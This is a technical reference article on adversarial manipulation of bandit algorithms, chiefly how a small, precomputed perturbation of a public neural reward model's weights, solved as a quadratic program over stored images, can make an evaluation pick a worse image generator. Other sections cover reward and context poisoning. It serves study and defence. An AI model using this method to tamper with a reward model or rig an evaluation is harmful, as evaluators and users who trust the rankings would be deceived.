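# Adversarial manipulation of bandit algorithms with neural-network reward models

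## The learner, its reward model and the attacker's access

A multi-armed bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, receives a reward after each choice, and uses the rewards so far to decide what to choose next. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to find the best one while paying for every try. Companies use these algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and prices, and statisticians have studied them for clinical trials. Since 2024 researchers have also used them to compare AI models, where the options are the models and the reward is a score for the chosen model's output.

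A second neural network often computes that score. An attacker who can change this network, or the data behind the choices, may be able to decide which option wins. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) studied an attacker who alters the scoring network's weights before the algorithm starts. They reported that a small, carefully computed change could keep the algorithm away from the best option. Other researchers have tampered with the rewards before they reach the algorithm, or with the information it consults before choosing. How much these attacks can do depends on the rule that turns scores into choices.

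### Choosing among image generators

Suppose an evaluator wants to find the best of K image generators. Each generator is an arm of the bandit. Pulling an arm means asking that generator for one image, which a neural network called the reward model then scores. This numerical score is the reward. The run lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon.

Images from one generator vary in quality, so the evaluator has to average over many of them to judge the generator. Yet every image from a weak generator uses as many resources as one from a strong generator. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes this as the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, in which collecting informative data and earning high reward compete for the same pulls. Always pulling the arm with the best average so far does not work, because the evaluator may never return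 to the best generator if its first image is poor.

Regret measures the waste. Write $\mu_i$ for the long-run average reward of arm i, $\mu^*$ for the largest of these averages, and $A_t$ for the arm pulled in round t. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}.$$

If three generators have long-run scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 (invented numbers), an algorithm that pulls them 50, 33 and 17 times in 100 rounds has a regret of 33 × 0.10 + 17 × 0.30 = 8.4. Here, an algorithm learns if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

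The best-known rule with this property is UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed in its standard form. It pulls every arm once, and after that always pulls the arm with the highest UCB score:

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{1}{N_i(t)}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i(t)} r\big(X^{(i)}_j\big) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_i(t)}}.$$

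Here $N_i(t)$ is the number of pulls of arm i up to round t, $X^{(i)}_j$ is the j-th image from generator i, and r is the reward model. The first term is the arm's average reward. The second is a bonus that shrinks with each pull of the arm and grows slowly between pulls, so the rule never permanently stops pulling any arm.

In the invented example, suppose that the averages after 100 rounds equal the long-run scores. The bonuses are then 0.429, 0.528 and 0.736, and the UCB scores are 1.129, 1.128 and 1.136. UCB pulls the worst generator next, but it would have pulled the first if that generator's average had been 0.01 higher. Scores are often this close because each pull lowers the bonus of the arm just pulled, which keeps levelling them. An attacker can therefore easily change a single choice, but has to change the right ones over a whole run, possibly with a single alteration made in advance.

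Auer and colleagues proved that UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. The theorem, quoted in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but a neural network's raw output can fall outside that range. If a network scores images from 1 to 10, an exploration bonus of 0.4 is small compared with the differences in quality, and UCB behaves much like the naive rule of choosing the option with the highest average reward.

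The guarantee is also weak over short runs. Cesa-Bianchi's lecture slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give its simplest form, in which regret is at most (8K/Δ) log T + 5K, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. For the three generators above and 100 rounds, this limit is about 1,120, while pulling the worst generator every round would give a regret of only 30. Hosseini and colleagues used T = 100 in many of their experiments, so the guarantee gives no useful limit on regret there, even without an attack.

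UCB looks for the arm with the highest average score under whatever reward model it has. If an altered model ranks the second generator first, UCB pulls the second generator, and regret computed from the altered scores stays low. The damage is visible only under the original model, so "the best arm" below always means the best arm under the unaltered reward model.

Explore-then-commit, a simpler rule, also appears in the attack literature. It pulls every arm a fixed number of times, then pulls the arm with the highest average reward for the rest of the run. Hosseini and colleagues gave each arm five exploratory pulls, so a single comparison of five-pull averages determined every later pull.

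Epsilon-greedy pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues attacked, ε starts at 0.1 and decays to a floor of 0.01, so nearly all late pulls go to the arm with the highest average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for both rules when their exploration is suitably tuned. This is a weaker guarantee than UCB's.

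### Fixed reward models and learners that train their own

In the running case, the reward model was trained by someone else and stays fixed during the run. The learner, meaning the bandit algorithm and any network it trains, stores only a count and an average for each arm. Hosseini and colleagues attacked two real reward models of this sort. ImageReward scores how well an image matches its prompt, and LAION's aesthetic predictor scores how good the image looks. Both models' weights are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so an evaluator can download them.

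Other learners train a network of their own on the rewards they receive. The standard example is NeuralUCB, from *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019). Each round begins with a context, a list of features for each arm. The features might describe a user and an article that the site could show. The network predicts each arm's reward from its features. NeuralUCB adds a bonus computed from the network's gradients, pulls the arm with the highest total, receives the actual reward from the environment, and retrains on everything it has seen. Because the best arm can change with the context, regret compares each pull with the best arm for that round. Zhou and colleagues proved that regret grows roughly as √T if expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, the network is very wide, and the contexts are sufficiently distinct.

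When a fixed network produces the reward, an attacker who changes its weights changes every score in the run. NeuralUCB's network only predicts the reward, and its weights are learned from past contexts and rewards, so an attacker who wants lasting influence over it has to manipulate those contexts or rewards.

Some systems combine both arrangements. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2024) describes a learner that chooses an image generator for each prompt. A fixed, pretrained network called CLIP scores the resulting image. This CLIPScore is 100 times the cosine of the angle between CLIP's numerical representations of the text and the image, with negative values set to zero. The learner uses the scores to fit a separate predictor of each generator's performance on the next prompt. These predictors are kernel regressions, which are simpler than neural networks. A tampered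 copy of CLIP would feed wrong scores into all of them. The margins between generators are also narrow. In one comparison in the paper, Stable Diffusion v1.5 beat a rival by 36.10 to 35.68 on prompts containing the word "car", but lost by 36.37 to 37.24 on prompts containing "dog".

### Why evaluators use bandits, and why they store the images

The main reason to use bandits in evaluation is to reduce cost. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2024), in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe the usual practice, in which an evaluator draws a large batch from every generator and compares the results. For the Fréchet distance, a common measure of image quality, the batch typically holds 10,000 to 50,000 images. This is expensive for large image or video models, and much of the money is spent on generators that could have been ruled out after a few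 hundred images. Their bandit algorithms drew five images per round for 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 images across all the generators, and increasingly drew from the better ones.

The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of a whole set of images with those of real photographs, so a single image has no such score. The UCB formula therefore has no per-image scores to average, and Hu and colleagues had to derive a special bonus for this distance. This affects how far the attacks in this literature reach.

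Rezaei, Farnia and Li (2024), in *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse*, move further from the textbook problem by looking for the best mixture of generators, on the grounds that several models together can produce more varied images than any one of them. For five generators of human faces, a mixture reached a Fréchet distance of 170.11, against 185.07 for the best single model (lower is better). Their algorithm's objectives include a term for every pair of images. If these pairwise terms are zero, the problem reduces to the ordinary bandit, with one reward per image. *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) examines a version of mixture selection without the UCB bonus.

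Hosseini and colleagues cite this line of research as the practice that their attack threatens. The attack fits PAK-UCB's scoring well, because a public network gives each image its own score. It fits the Fréchet distance and the mixtures less well, because its derivation assumes that an arm's score is an average of separate rewards plus a bonus. Altered weights could still distort those measures, since they also pass every image through a pretrained network.

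The attack also relies on the habit of reusing logged data. A single bandit run saves images, but an evaluator who wants to compare UCB with explore-then-commit, or to try several settings of the same algorithm, would have to generate new images for each run. Instead, the evaluator generates a stock of images from each generator once, stores them in order and replays them, so the j-th pull of generator i reads the j-th stored image. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as an increasingly common alternative to live evaluation, and say that evaluators also tend to try one metric after another on the same stored data. Rezaei and colleagues used generated images from a public repository for some of their experiments.

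Generating the images in advance weakens the original argument for a bandit, because the algorithm no longer reduces how many images must be generated. An evaluator could score them all and compare simple averages. The remaining reasons to use a bandit are to score fewer images, which matters when the reward model is slow, and to test the bandit algorithm itself.

Replay also makes the run predictable. UCB makes no random choices, except possibly to break ties, so with stored images in a fixed order, the reward model's weights determine the sequence of pulls. Anyone who has the images, the weights and the selection rule can run the evaluation in advance and see which arm will be chosen in each round, and by what margin. With epsilon-greedy, random pulls make this forecast only partly reliable.

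### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can reach such a system at several points. The table sets out what each one demands.

| Access point | What the attacker must know | When it must be present | How cost is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights before the run | The weights, the bandit rule, and the logged data in the order in which the learner will read them | Once, before the run | Euclidean norm of the perturbation δ, the vector added to the weights |
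| Rewards in transit | The arm pulled and its reward, round by round | Throughout the run, between the source of the reward and the learner | Sum of the absolute changes to the rewards over all rounds |
| Contexts before a choice | The current contexts and the learner's past choices, from which the attacker can build an imitation of the learner | In every attacked round, before the pull | Largest change allowed to any one feature, plus a budget for the whole run |
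| Logged data | To read them: nothing else. To alter them with a purpose: the reward model and the bandit rule | Before the run, with permission to write if the aim is to alter them | Number of altered samples, or the size of the changes |

The attacker in Hosseini and colleagues' work can modify the reward model and read the logged data, but it cannot change the data or interfere while the learner runs. They argue that this is more realistic than earlier attacks, which require access to a private server during the run. Here, the attacker can post a poisoned reward model online for someone to download.

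The attacker needs considerable knowledge, because they must have the exact images that the learner will score, in the right order. This is plausible if the images come from a public repository. An evaluator who generates a private set of images reveals much less, and downloading a tampered model does not by itself give the attacker those images.

Reward poisoning, which means changing the rewards during learning, suits systems such as recommenders, where the reward is a user's click that arrives over a network. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, note that an adversary could intercept and modify the data packets that carry such rewards. When an evaluator runs a downloaded scoring network on a local machine, there is no comparable traffic to intercept.

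Telikani and Gandomi attack the contexts. Their attacker, AdvBandit, observes the true contexts and the arms that the learner pulls, but no rewards, weights or gradients. It can change each feature by at most a fixed amount ε. They define the total budget as the sum of these changes over all arms and rounds, but in their printed algorithm the budget falls by one with each attacked round, so it limits the number of attacked rounds. They consider context poisoning the hardest of the attacks to carry out, because the attacker has to act before it knows which arm the learner will pull.

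The costs in the last column can't be converted into one another. Reward poisoning adds to its total in every round, while a change to the weights is counted once, by its norm, and then affects every image in the run. A change with a small norm leaves the weights almost untouched but can still change the scores a lot. In a linear reward model, where the reward is $w^\top X$ for a list of image features X, a perturbation δ changes the score by $\delta^\top X$, which can be as large as the norm of δ times the norm of X. With 10,000 independent features, each of mean zero and variance one, X has a norm of about 100, so a δ of norm 0.1 could change a single score by up to about 10.

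### What the attacker wants

The most demanding goal is to control every pull. In this full-trajectory attack, the attacker chooses an arm for each round in advance, and the learner must follow that schedule to the end. Few attackers would need that much control, so the attack is mainly useful for testing how completely a learner can be manipulated.

Promoting a target arm is a more natural aim. The maker of a mediocre generator wants the evaluation to settle on that generator, meaning that the learner pulls its arm in almost every round. When the best arm changes with the context, the target can change too, and Telikani and Gandomi let their attacker pick a new target in each round.

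A competitor may not care which generator wins as long as the best one loses. An avoidance attack keeps the best arm from being chosen, or at least keeps its number of pulls below some threshold. Under UCB that number cannot be zero, because the algorithm starts by pulling every arm once. Hosseini and colleagues give two versions of the attack. Their "trajectory-free" version names a substitute arm for every round after the initial pulls and requires the substitute to outscore the best arm. The Online Score-Aware (OSA) version intervenes only in rounds where the best arm would otherwise win.

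These goals are nested. Forcing a schedule that consists of one inferior arm also promotes that arm, and promoting it keeps the best arm out of nearly all rounds. The reverse does not hold, because an avoidance attack does not determine which other arm the learner pulls instead. For the same learner and data, the smallest perturbation that stops the learner from pulling the best arm after the opening pulls is therefore never larger than the smallest one that forces a complete schedule without that arm.

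## Steering a bandit with a linear reward model

Researchers had worked out how to attack the rewards in a learner's log before anyone attacked the reward model. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes a news website that records clicks during the day and updates its recommendation algorithm at night. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. Before the update, an attacker changes some of the recorded rewards so that the next day the site shows a chosen article to a chosen type of visitor.

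The site's algorithm learns a list of weights for each article by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It multiplies these weights by the visitor's features to predict a reward, adds an exploration bonus, and shows the article with the highest total. Ridge regression is linear in the rewards, so changes to the logged rewards change the prediction proportionally. The bonus depends only on past visitors' features, which the attacker does not change. The target article therefore outscores a given rival when the changes satisfy a linear inequality, and there is one inequality for each rival. The attacker wants the changes with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy all the inequalities. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

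A strict inequality has no smallest solution, because the attacker can always get a little closer to the boundary. Ma and colleagues therefore required the target to win by a margin of 0.001. In one of their simulated trials, the five arms had scores of 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818, and the attacker wanted the second arm to win. After the attack, the scores were 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604. The attack raised the target's score and lowered those of the two leading arms until the target led both by 0.001. The other two scores were already low enough to leave unchanged.

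All 100 attacks that Ma and colleagues simulated succeeded. The median ratio of the norm of the changes to the norm of the original rewards was 0.26. They took this to mean that the attacker needs to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio measures the relative size of the changes, not the number of rewards altered. Their test on Yahoo news data gives a better idea of the effort. With 20 articles and 8,000 logged visits, the attacker had to turn between 9 and 82 non-clicks into clicks, depending on the type of visitor targeted. The attack also changed what other visitors saw. For two of the three targeted visitor types, about half of the test visits would have led to a different article, which a site might well notice. For the third, 7.5% would have.

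Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, applied the same idea to bandits without contexts, including UCB and epsilon-greedy. An arm's average is linear in its rewards, so the attacker again needs to satisfy one linear inequality for each non-target arm. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower all of another arm's rewards by the same amount until the target ranks above it. They also covered Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each arm from a distribution around its average and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For this rule, they limited the probability that any other arm's draw exceeds the target's. The resulting constraint is nonlinear, but the problem is still convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

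Liu and Shroff's simulation used five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, and the target was the arm with the lowest expected reward. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, but this is not very informative, because they counted an attack as successful if the altered data satisfied the constraints, and the solver had chosen the data to do so. The size of the changes is more informative: the norm of the changes stayed below 10% of the norm of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, below 5% for Thompson sampling and below 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed the smallest changes because it keeps the arms' scores so close together.

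These attacks target a single decision. Liu and Shroff force the choice in round T + 1, right after the log ends. Forcing that one choice is enough if the learner updates in batches and keeps the same policy between updates. A learner that updates after every pull can return to the best arm one round later, so the attacker also needs inequalities for the later rounds.

### From a comparison of two arms to a quadratic program

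The attack by Hosseini and colleagues adds a single vector δ to the weights. This changes every reward, so in every round the same δ has to produce the result the attacker wants. An attacker who edits a log can instead change each reward separately.

Take a linear reward model, and write $S_i$ for the average of the samples that the learner has read from arm i so far. This is a vector with one entry per feature. The arm's average reward is $w^\top S_i$ under the original weights and $(w+\delta)^\top S_i$ under the altered ones. After t pulls, arm i beats arm j if

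$$(w+\delta)^\top S_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_i}} \;>\; (w+\delta)^\top S_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_j}},$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of pulls so far. Moving everything that doesn't involve δ to the right gives

$$\delta^\top (S_i - S_j) \;>\; \sqrt{2\log t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\right) - w^\top (S_i - S_j).$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which arm i trails arm j under the original weights. If it is negative, arm i is already ahead, and the inequality requires that δ not cancel that lead.

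This is linear in δ only if the attacker knows the counts $N_i$ and $N_j$. In general they depend on δ, since altered weights change the early pulls, and the early pulls determine which samples enter the later averages. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attacker first choose which arm the learner should pull in each round. The counts are then known, and so are the averages, because the stored samples come in a fixed order. They conclude in Theorem 3.1 that the attack is a quadratic program that minimises $\|\delta\|^2$ subject to linear inequalities.

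Each inequality restricts δ to one side of a hyperplane. The smallest successful δ is the point closest to the origin that satisfies every inequality. With a single inequality, if arm i trails arm j by g, the length of this δ is g divided by the length of $S_i - S_j$. Swapping two arms therefore takes a smaller perturbation when their average samples lie farther apart, even if they lie apart in directions that the original reward model ignores.

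### An example with three features

This example, made for this report, has two arms and three features per sample. The original weights are w = (1, 0, 0), so only the first feature affects the reward. The first stored sample of arm 1 is (1, 0, 0), with a reward of 1, and the first stored sample of arm 2 is (0, 1, 0), with a reward of 0. UCB first pulls each arm once, and the attacker wants its third pull to be arm 2.

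Both arms have one pull, so their bonuses are equal and cancel. The difference between the samples is (−1, 1, 0), and arm 2 trails by 1. The inequality is

$$-\delta_1 + \delta_2 > 1.$$

The closest point to the origin on this boundary is δ = (−0.5, 0.5, 0), with a norm of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The altered weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and both samples now score 0.5. The attacker has to go slightly further to break this tie, so Hosseini and colleagues add a margin of one millionth to each inequality.

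Now suppose the attacker also wants arm 2 on the fourth pull, and arm 2's second sample is again (0, 1, 0). Its average sample has not changed, but it has two pulls against arm 1's one, so its bonus is smaller. After three pulls the bonuses are $\sqrt{2\log 3} = 1.482$ for arm 1 and $\sqrt{\log 3} = 1.048$ for arm 2. Arm 2 has to make up this difference of 0.434 as well as the original gap of 1:

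$$-\delta_1 + \delta_2 > 1.434.$$

The smallest solution is δ = (−0.717, 0.717, 0), with a norm of 1.01. One more pull has raised the norm by more than 40%, because the attacker can only push further in the same direction.

Suppose instead that the second sample is (0, 1, 4). Its original reward is still 0, because the original weights ignore the third feature. But arm 2's average sample is now (0, 1, 2), and the inequality for the fourth pull becomes

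$$-\delta_1 + \delta_2 + 2\delta_3 > 1.434.$$

The inequality for the third pull is the same as before. The attacker can keep (−0.5, 0.5) in the first two positions and cover the missing 0.434 by setting $\delta_3$ to 0.217. The norm is $\sqrt{0.25+0.25+0.047}$, or 0.74, so forcing the fourth pull barely increases it. The second sample's score rises from 0 under the original model to 1.37 under the altered one.

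| Second sample of arm 2 | Its original reward | Smallest norm that forces the third and fourth pulls |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.01 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.96 |
| (0, 1, 4) | 0 | 0.74 |
| (0, 1, 40) | 0 | 0.71 |

In the last row the norm is 0.71 to two decimals, the same as for the third pull alone. Changing the sign of the third feature, as in the sample (0, 1, −4), flips the sign of $\delta_3$ but leaves the norm unchanged. The variation can also be spread over several features. Sixteen irrelevant features with a value of 1 each would lower the norm exactly as much as one with a value of 4, because only the Euclidean length of that part of the sample matters. Real images vary in thousands of ways that don't affect a reward model's predictions, which gives an attacker a great deal of irrelevant variation to use. Hosseini and colleagues prove a general bound on the norm for high-dimensional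 data.

The logarithm in the paper's UCB rule uses the number of pulls so far, which is 3 before the fourth pull. The paper's proof numbers the rounds differently and would use 4. The norms for the first and third rows would then be 1.05 and 0.75, which is not a substantive difference.

### Three versions of the attack on UCB

With more arms and rounds, the attacker has to decide which comparisons to control. Hosseini and colleagues describe three versions of the attack that differ only in which inequalities they include.

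The full-trajectory attack requires the scheduled arm to beat every other arm in every round after the opening pulls. This gives (T − K)(K − 1) inequalities, or 194 for three arms and 100 rounds. Any δ that satisfies them all is certain to work on the stored data. The opening pulls don't depend on δ, so the pull counts match the schedule in the first round where the inequalities apply. The bandit then pulls the scheduled arm, so the counts also match in the next round, and so on to the end.

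In the trajectory-free attack, the scheduled substitute only has to beat the best arm, which leaves T − K inequalities, or 97 in the same case. The attacker can choose the schedule, and Hosseini and colleagues rotated through the inferior arms.

The two lists are identical with two arms, but with three or more, the shorter list has a gap that the paper does not discuss. Suppose arm 2 is scheduled and scores higher than the best arm, but arm 3 scores higher than both. The learner pulls arm 3, and from then on the learner's counts and averages differ from the ones the attacker used. The best arm may still lose every round, but the remaining inequalities no longer guarantee it. An attacker can check whether it does by replaying the whole run with the altered weights.

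The Online Score-Aware (OSA) attack builds its list during a simulated run. Despite its name, the attacker does all of this in advance, on the stored data:

1. Start with δ = 0 and pull every arm once.
2. In each later round, compute every arm's UCB score under the current δ.
3. If the best arm does not have the highest score, pull the arm that does and go on to the next round.
4. If the best arm does have the highest score, add one inequality that puts the runner-up ahead of it. Then find the smallest δ that satisfies all the inequalities collected so far, and pull the runner-up.
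5. After the last round, add the final δ to the weights of the real model.

In the three-feature example, OSA would add its first inequality at the third pull and get δ = (−0.5, 0.5, 0), plus the tiny margin. At the fourth pull, arm 1 would lead again because its bonus is larger, unless arm 2's second sample scored well enough under the new weights. The sample (0, 1, 4) would not, because this δ leaves the third weight at zero, so OSA would add a second inequality and end at 0.74.

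The runner-up is a sensible choice because it has the smallest deficit to make up. But choosing it round by round does not guarantee the smallest δ overall, because a different substitute might have allowed a smaller one. The paper's pseudocode also contains an error: in a round that needs an inequality, it uses the top-scoring arm instead of the runner-up specified in the text. If implemented as written, the constraint compares the best arm with itself and requires 0 to be at least one millionth, which no δ can achieve.

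OSA can also fail, because it changes δ during the simulated run, while the real learner uses the final δ from the first round onward. Early pulls may therefore differ from the simulated ones, and no inequality covers the rounds that OSA skipped. The attacker can again replay the run and add inequalities if the learner pulls the best arm. Despite this problem, Hosseini and colleagues report a 100% success rate on synthetic data for all three versions of the attack.

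| Version | What each inequality requires | Number of inequalities | Guaranteed on the stored data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | The scheduled arm beats one other arm | (T − K)(K − 1) | Yes |
| Trajectory-free | The scheduled substitute beats the best arm | T − K | With two arms; otherwise only after a replay |
| OSA | The runner-up beats the best arm, in rounds that the best arm would win | Grows roughly like log T in experiments | Only after a replay |

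The number of inequalities largely determines the computing time. For m inequalities and d features, Hosseini and colleagues estimate the work at about $m^3 + dm^2$ operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features, the full-trajectory attack takes about 45 million operations and the trajectory-free one about 10 million. OSA solves a new program each time it adds an inequality, but the programs are small, so adding ten inequalities would take about 0.4 million operations in total. The difference grows quickly with the number of arms and rounds. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the full-trajectory attack has 8,910 inequalities and the trajectory-free one has 990.

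OSA was much faster than the other two in their timing experiments, in line with this estimate. Its list grew only like log T in experiments, and Hosseini and colleagues say that a full theoretical analysis of OSA is beyond the scope of their paper. For attackers, speed mainly determines how large an evaluation they can run. A modern computer could easily handle any of these workloads at 100 rounds.

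UCB's exploration bonus also makes complete avoidance harder. If the attack works from the first round after the opening pulls, the learner pulls the best arm only once, so that arm's average remains the score of a single stored image while its bonus keeps growing. By this reference's own calculation, for three arms and 100 rounds, the bonus before the last pull is 3.03, while a rival with 49 pulls has a bonus of 0.43. The rival's altered average must therefore exceed the altered score of that one image by 2.60. If rewards originally lay between 0 and 1, averages could differ by at most 1, so the altered model has to produce scores outside the original range. An attacker who tolerates five pulls of the best arm needs a difference of only about 0.9 at the end. Most evaluators would still pick the wrong generator, since the best arm would have received only 5 of the 100 pulls.

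### Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy

Explore-then-commit is much easier to attack, because it has no bonuses and makes only one comparison. To keep the best arm from winning it, the attacker needs only one inequality, which puts some rival's average above the best arm's:

$$\delta^\top (S_i - S_1) > w^\top (S_1 - S_i),$$

where arm 1 is the best arm and each average covers the exploratory samples. No solver is needed. The smallest δ points from $S_1$ towards $S_i$, and its norm is the difference in average reward divided by the distance between the two average samples. The attacker can work this out for each of the K − 1 rivals and take the cheapest. To make one particular rival win, the attacker needs K − 1 inequalities, one for each arm it has to beat.

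In the three-feature example, a change of norm 0.71 would make a learner with one exploratory pull per arm commit to arm 2, regardless of the run's length. Against UCB, the same change controlled only the third pull. With three arms, 100 rounds and five exploratory pulls per arm, the attacker controls the last 85 pulls but can't prevent the five exploratory pulls of the best arm.

More exploration makes this attack harder, though it does so slowly. Averaging over more samples brings the average samples of two arms closer together unless the arms really differ, so the attacker has less distance to work with. Suppose again that each sample has 10,000 independent features of variance one, and ignore any difference between the arms' true means. Two averages of five samples then lie about 63 apart, and two averages of twenty samples about 32 apart. Quadrupling the exploration would double the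 cost of closing a given gap. If the gap in average reward were 0.10, the norm would rise from about 0.0016 to 0.0032. (These figures are also this reference's own.)

Epsilon-greedy has no bonuses either, so an inequality for a round where the learner exploits contains only the two averages. The random pulls complicate the attack because the attacker can't prevent them and they change the counts, so the attacker does not know in advance which samples each average will include.

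Liu and Shroff met the first difficulty in their attack on logged rewards and accepted a small probability of failure. A learner that explores with probability ε pulls an arm other than the target with probability ε(K − 1)/K, whatever the attacker does. In an avoidance attack, the learner still pulls the best arm at random with probability ε/K. With three arms, 100 rounds, and ε falling from 0.1 to 0.01, as in the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, it would pull the best arm at random between 0.3 and 3 times on average.

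The second difficulty can be solved while keeping the problem a quadratic program, though neither paper gives this solution. The attacker picks a substitute arm and adds one unknown, a threshold c. Every running average of the substitute (over its first sample, its first two, its first three and so on) must lie above c, and every running average of the best arm must lie below it. These are at most 2T linear inequalities in δ and c. If they hold, the best arm can't have the highest average once the learner has tried both arms, whatever order the random pulls come in. This requires a larger δ than the attacker would need if the random draws were known, because the inequalities also cover counts that never occur.

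Hosseini and colleagues report a 100% success rate for their attack against both explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy. For explore-then-commit, this follows from the algebra, because a single inequality determines the outcome. With epsilon-greedy, some random pulls will hit the best arm over enough runs, so a rate of 100% presumably either allows for a few such pulls or assumes that the attacker knows the random draws.

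## Extending the method to neural networks

The score of a linear reward model changes in proportion to any change in the weights. The score of a neural network does not, because the network multiplies weights by each other. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, or neurons:

$$f(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k \max(0,\; u_k^\top X).$$

Hidden unit k computes $\max(0, u_k^\top X)$, where $X$ is the input and $u_k$ is the unit's vector of hidden weights. The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The output layer multiplies each unit's value by its output weight $v_k$ and adds the results. A unit is on for a given input if $u_k^\top X$ is positive, and off otherwise. If an attacker changes both $u_k$ and $v_k$, the output includes a term containing the product of the two changes, and a large enough change to $u_k$ switches the unit on or off.

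Either effect breaks the quadratic program from the linear case. Suppose a network has one unit, with a hidden weight of 2 and an output weight of 2, and the sample is a single feature equal to 1. The score is 4, and the attacker wants to lower it to 2. Lowering either weight to 1 works. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 1.5 and the score is 2.25, which is too high. With linear inequalities, the point halfway between two solutions is always a solution, and efficient solvers depend on this.

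### Tangent features in place of inputs

Hosseini and colleagues get the linear inequalities back by approximating the network. Write θ for all of its weights together. The first-order approximation, or linearisation, is

$$f(\theta+\delta; X) \approx f(\theta; X) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta; X)^\top \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how quickly the score of X changes as each weight changes. Its entries are the tangent features of X. In the network above, the tangent feature for a unit's output weight is the unit's output. The tangent features for its hidden weights are the input multiplied by $v_k$ if the unit is on, and zeros if it is off. The formula for the hidden weights also appears in *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks* (2022). For a linear reward model, the tangent features are X itself.

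The approximation is linear in the weights but generally not in the input (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*). Two similar images can have quite different tangent features if they activate different units.

Let $F_i$ be the average score of arm i's samples under the original weights, and $G_i$ the average of their tangent features. After t pulls, arm i beats arm j in the linearised model if

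$$\delta^\top (G_i - G_j) \;>\; \sqrt{2\log t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_j}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\right) - (F_i - F_j).$$

This is the inequality from the linear case, with $G_i$ in place of the average sample and $F_i$ in place of its score. The attacker computes one gradient, at the original weights, for each stored image that the run will use. The rest of the method stays the same. Corollary 3.2 in Hosseini and colleagues' paper reduces the attack on a network to a quadratic program with D variables, where D is the number of weights. The corollary applies to "asymptotically wide" networks, so it gives no guarantee for a network of a given size.

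The program is much larger for a neural network than for a linear model. A network with 1,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons has about 3 million weights. By the paper's estimate, the trajectory-free attack with 97 inequalities would take about 28 billion operations, compared with 10 million for a linear model with 1,000 features. Storing the attack's 97 gradient differences for the network would take just over a gigabyte. These demands are still modest for an ordinary computer. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests over 100 rounds, attacks on networks with 3,000 or 6,000 hidden neurons took between 3 and 22 seconds against explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy.

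### Why wide networks are nearly linear

The linearisation ignores curvature, which is the change in the gradient as the weights move. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, measures this curvature, and its norm is the strongest curvature in any direction. If the network is smooth, the error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2\,\|H\|,$$

taking the largest value of ‖H‖ between the original and the altered weights. The attack is on safe ground if this error is small compared with the change in score that it needs.

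In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explained why width helps. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, fixed output weights of 1 or −1, and an output divided by √m. Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is at most a constant divided by √m. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, so it also shrinks like 1/√m. The squared norm of the gradient stays roughly constant because it is the sum of m contributions, each of order 1/m. In a wider network the attacker can therefore move the score just as far with a δ of the same norm, but the curvature is weaker.

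Liu and colleagues extended this result to deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, then with high probability the norm of the Hessian is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, everywhere within a fixed distance of the starting point. They also showed that the result depends on the architecture.

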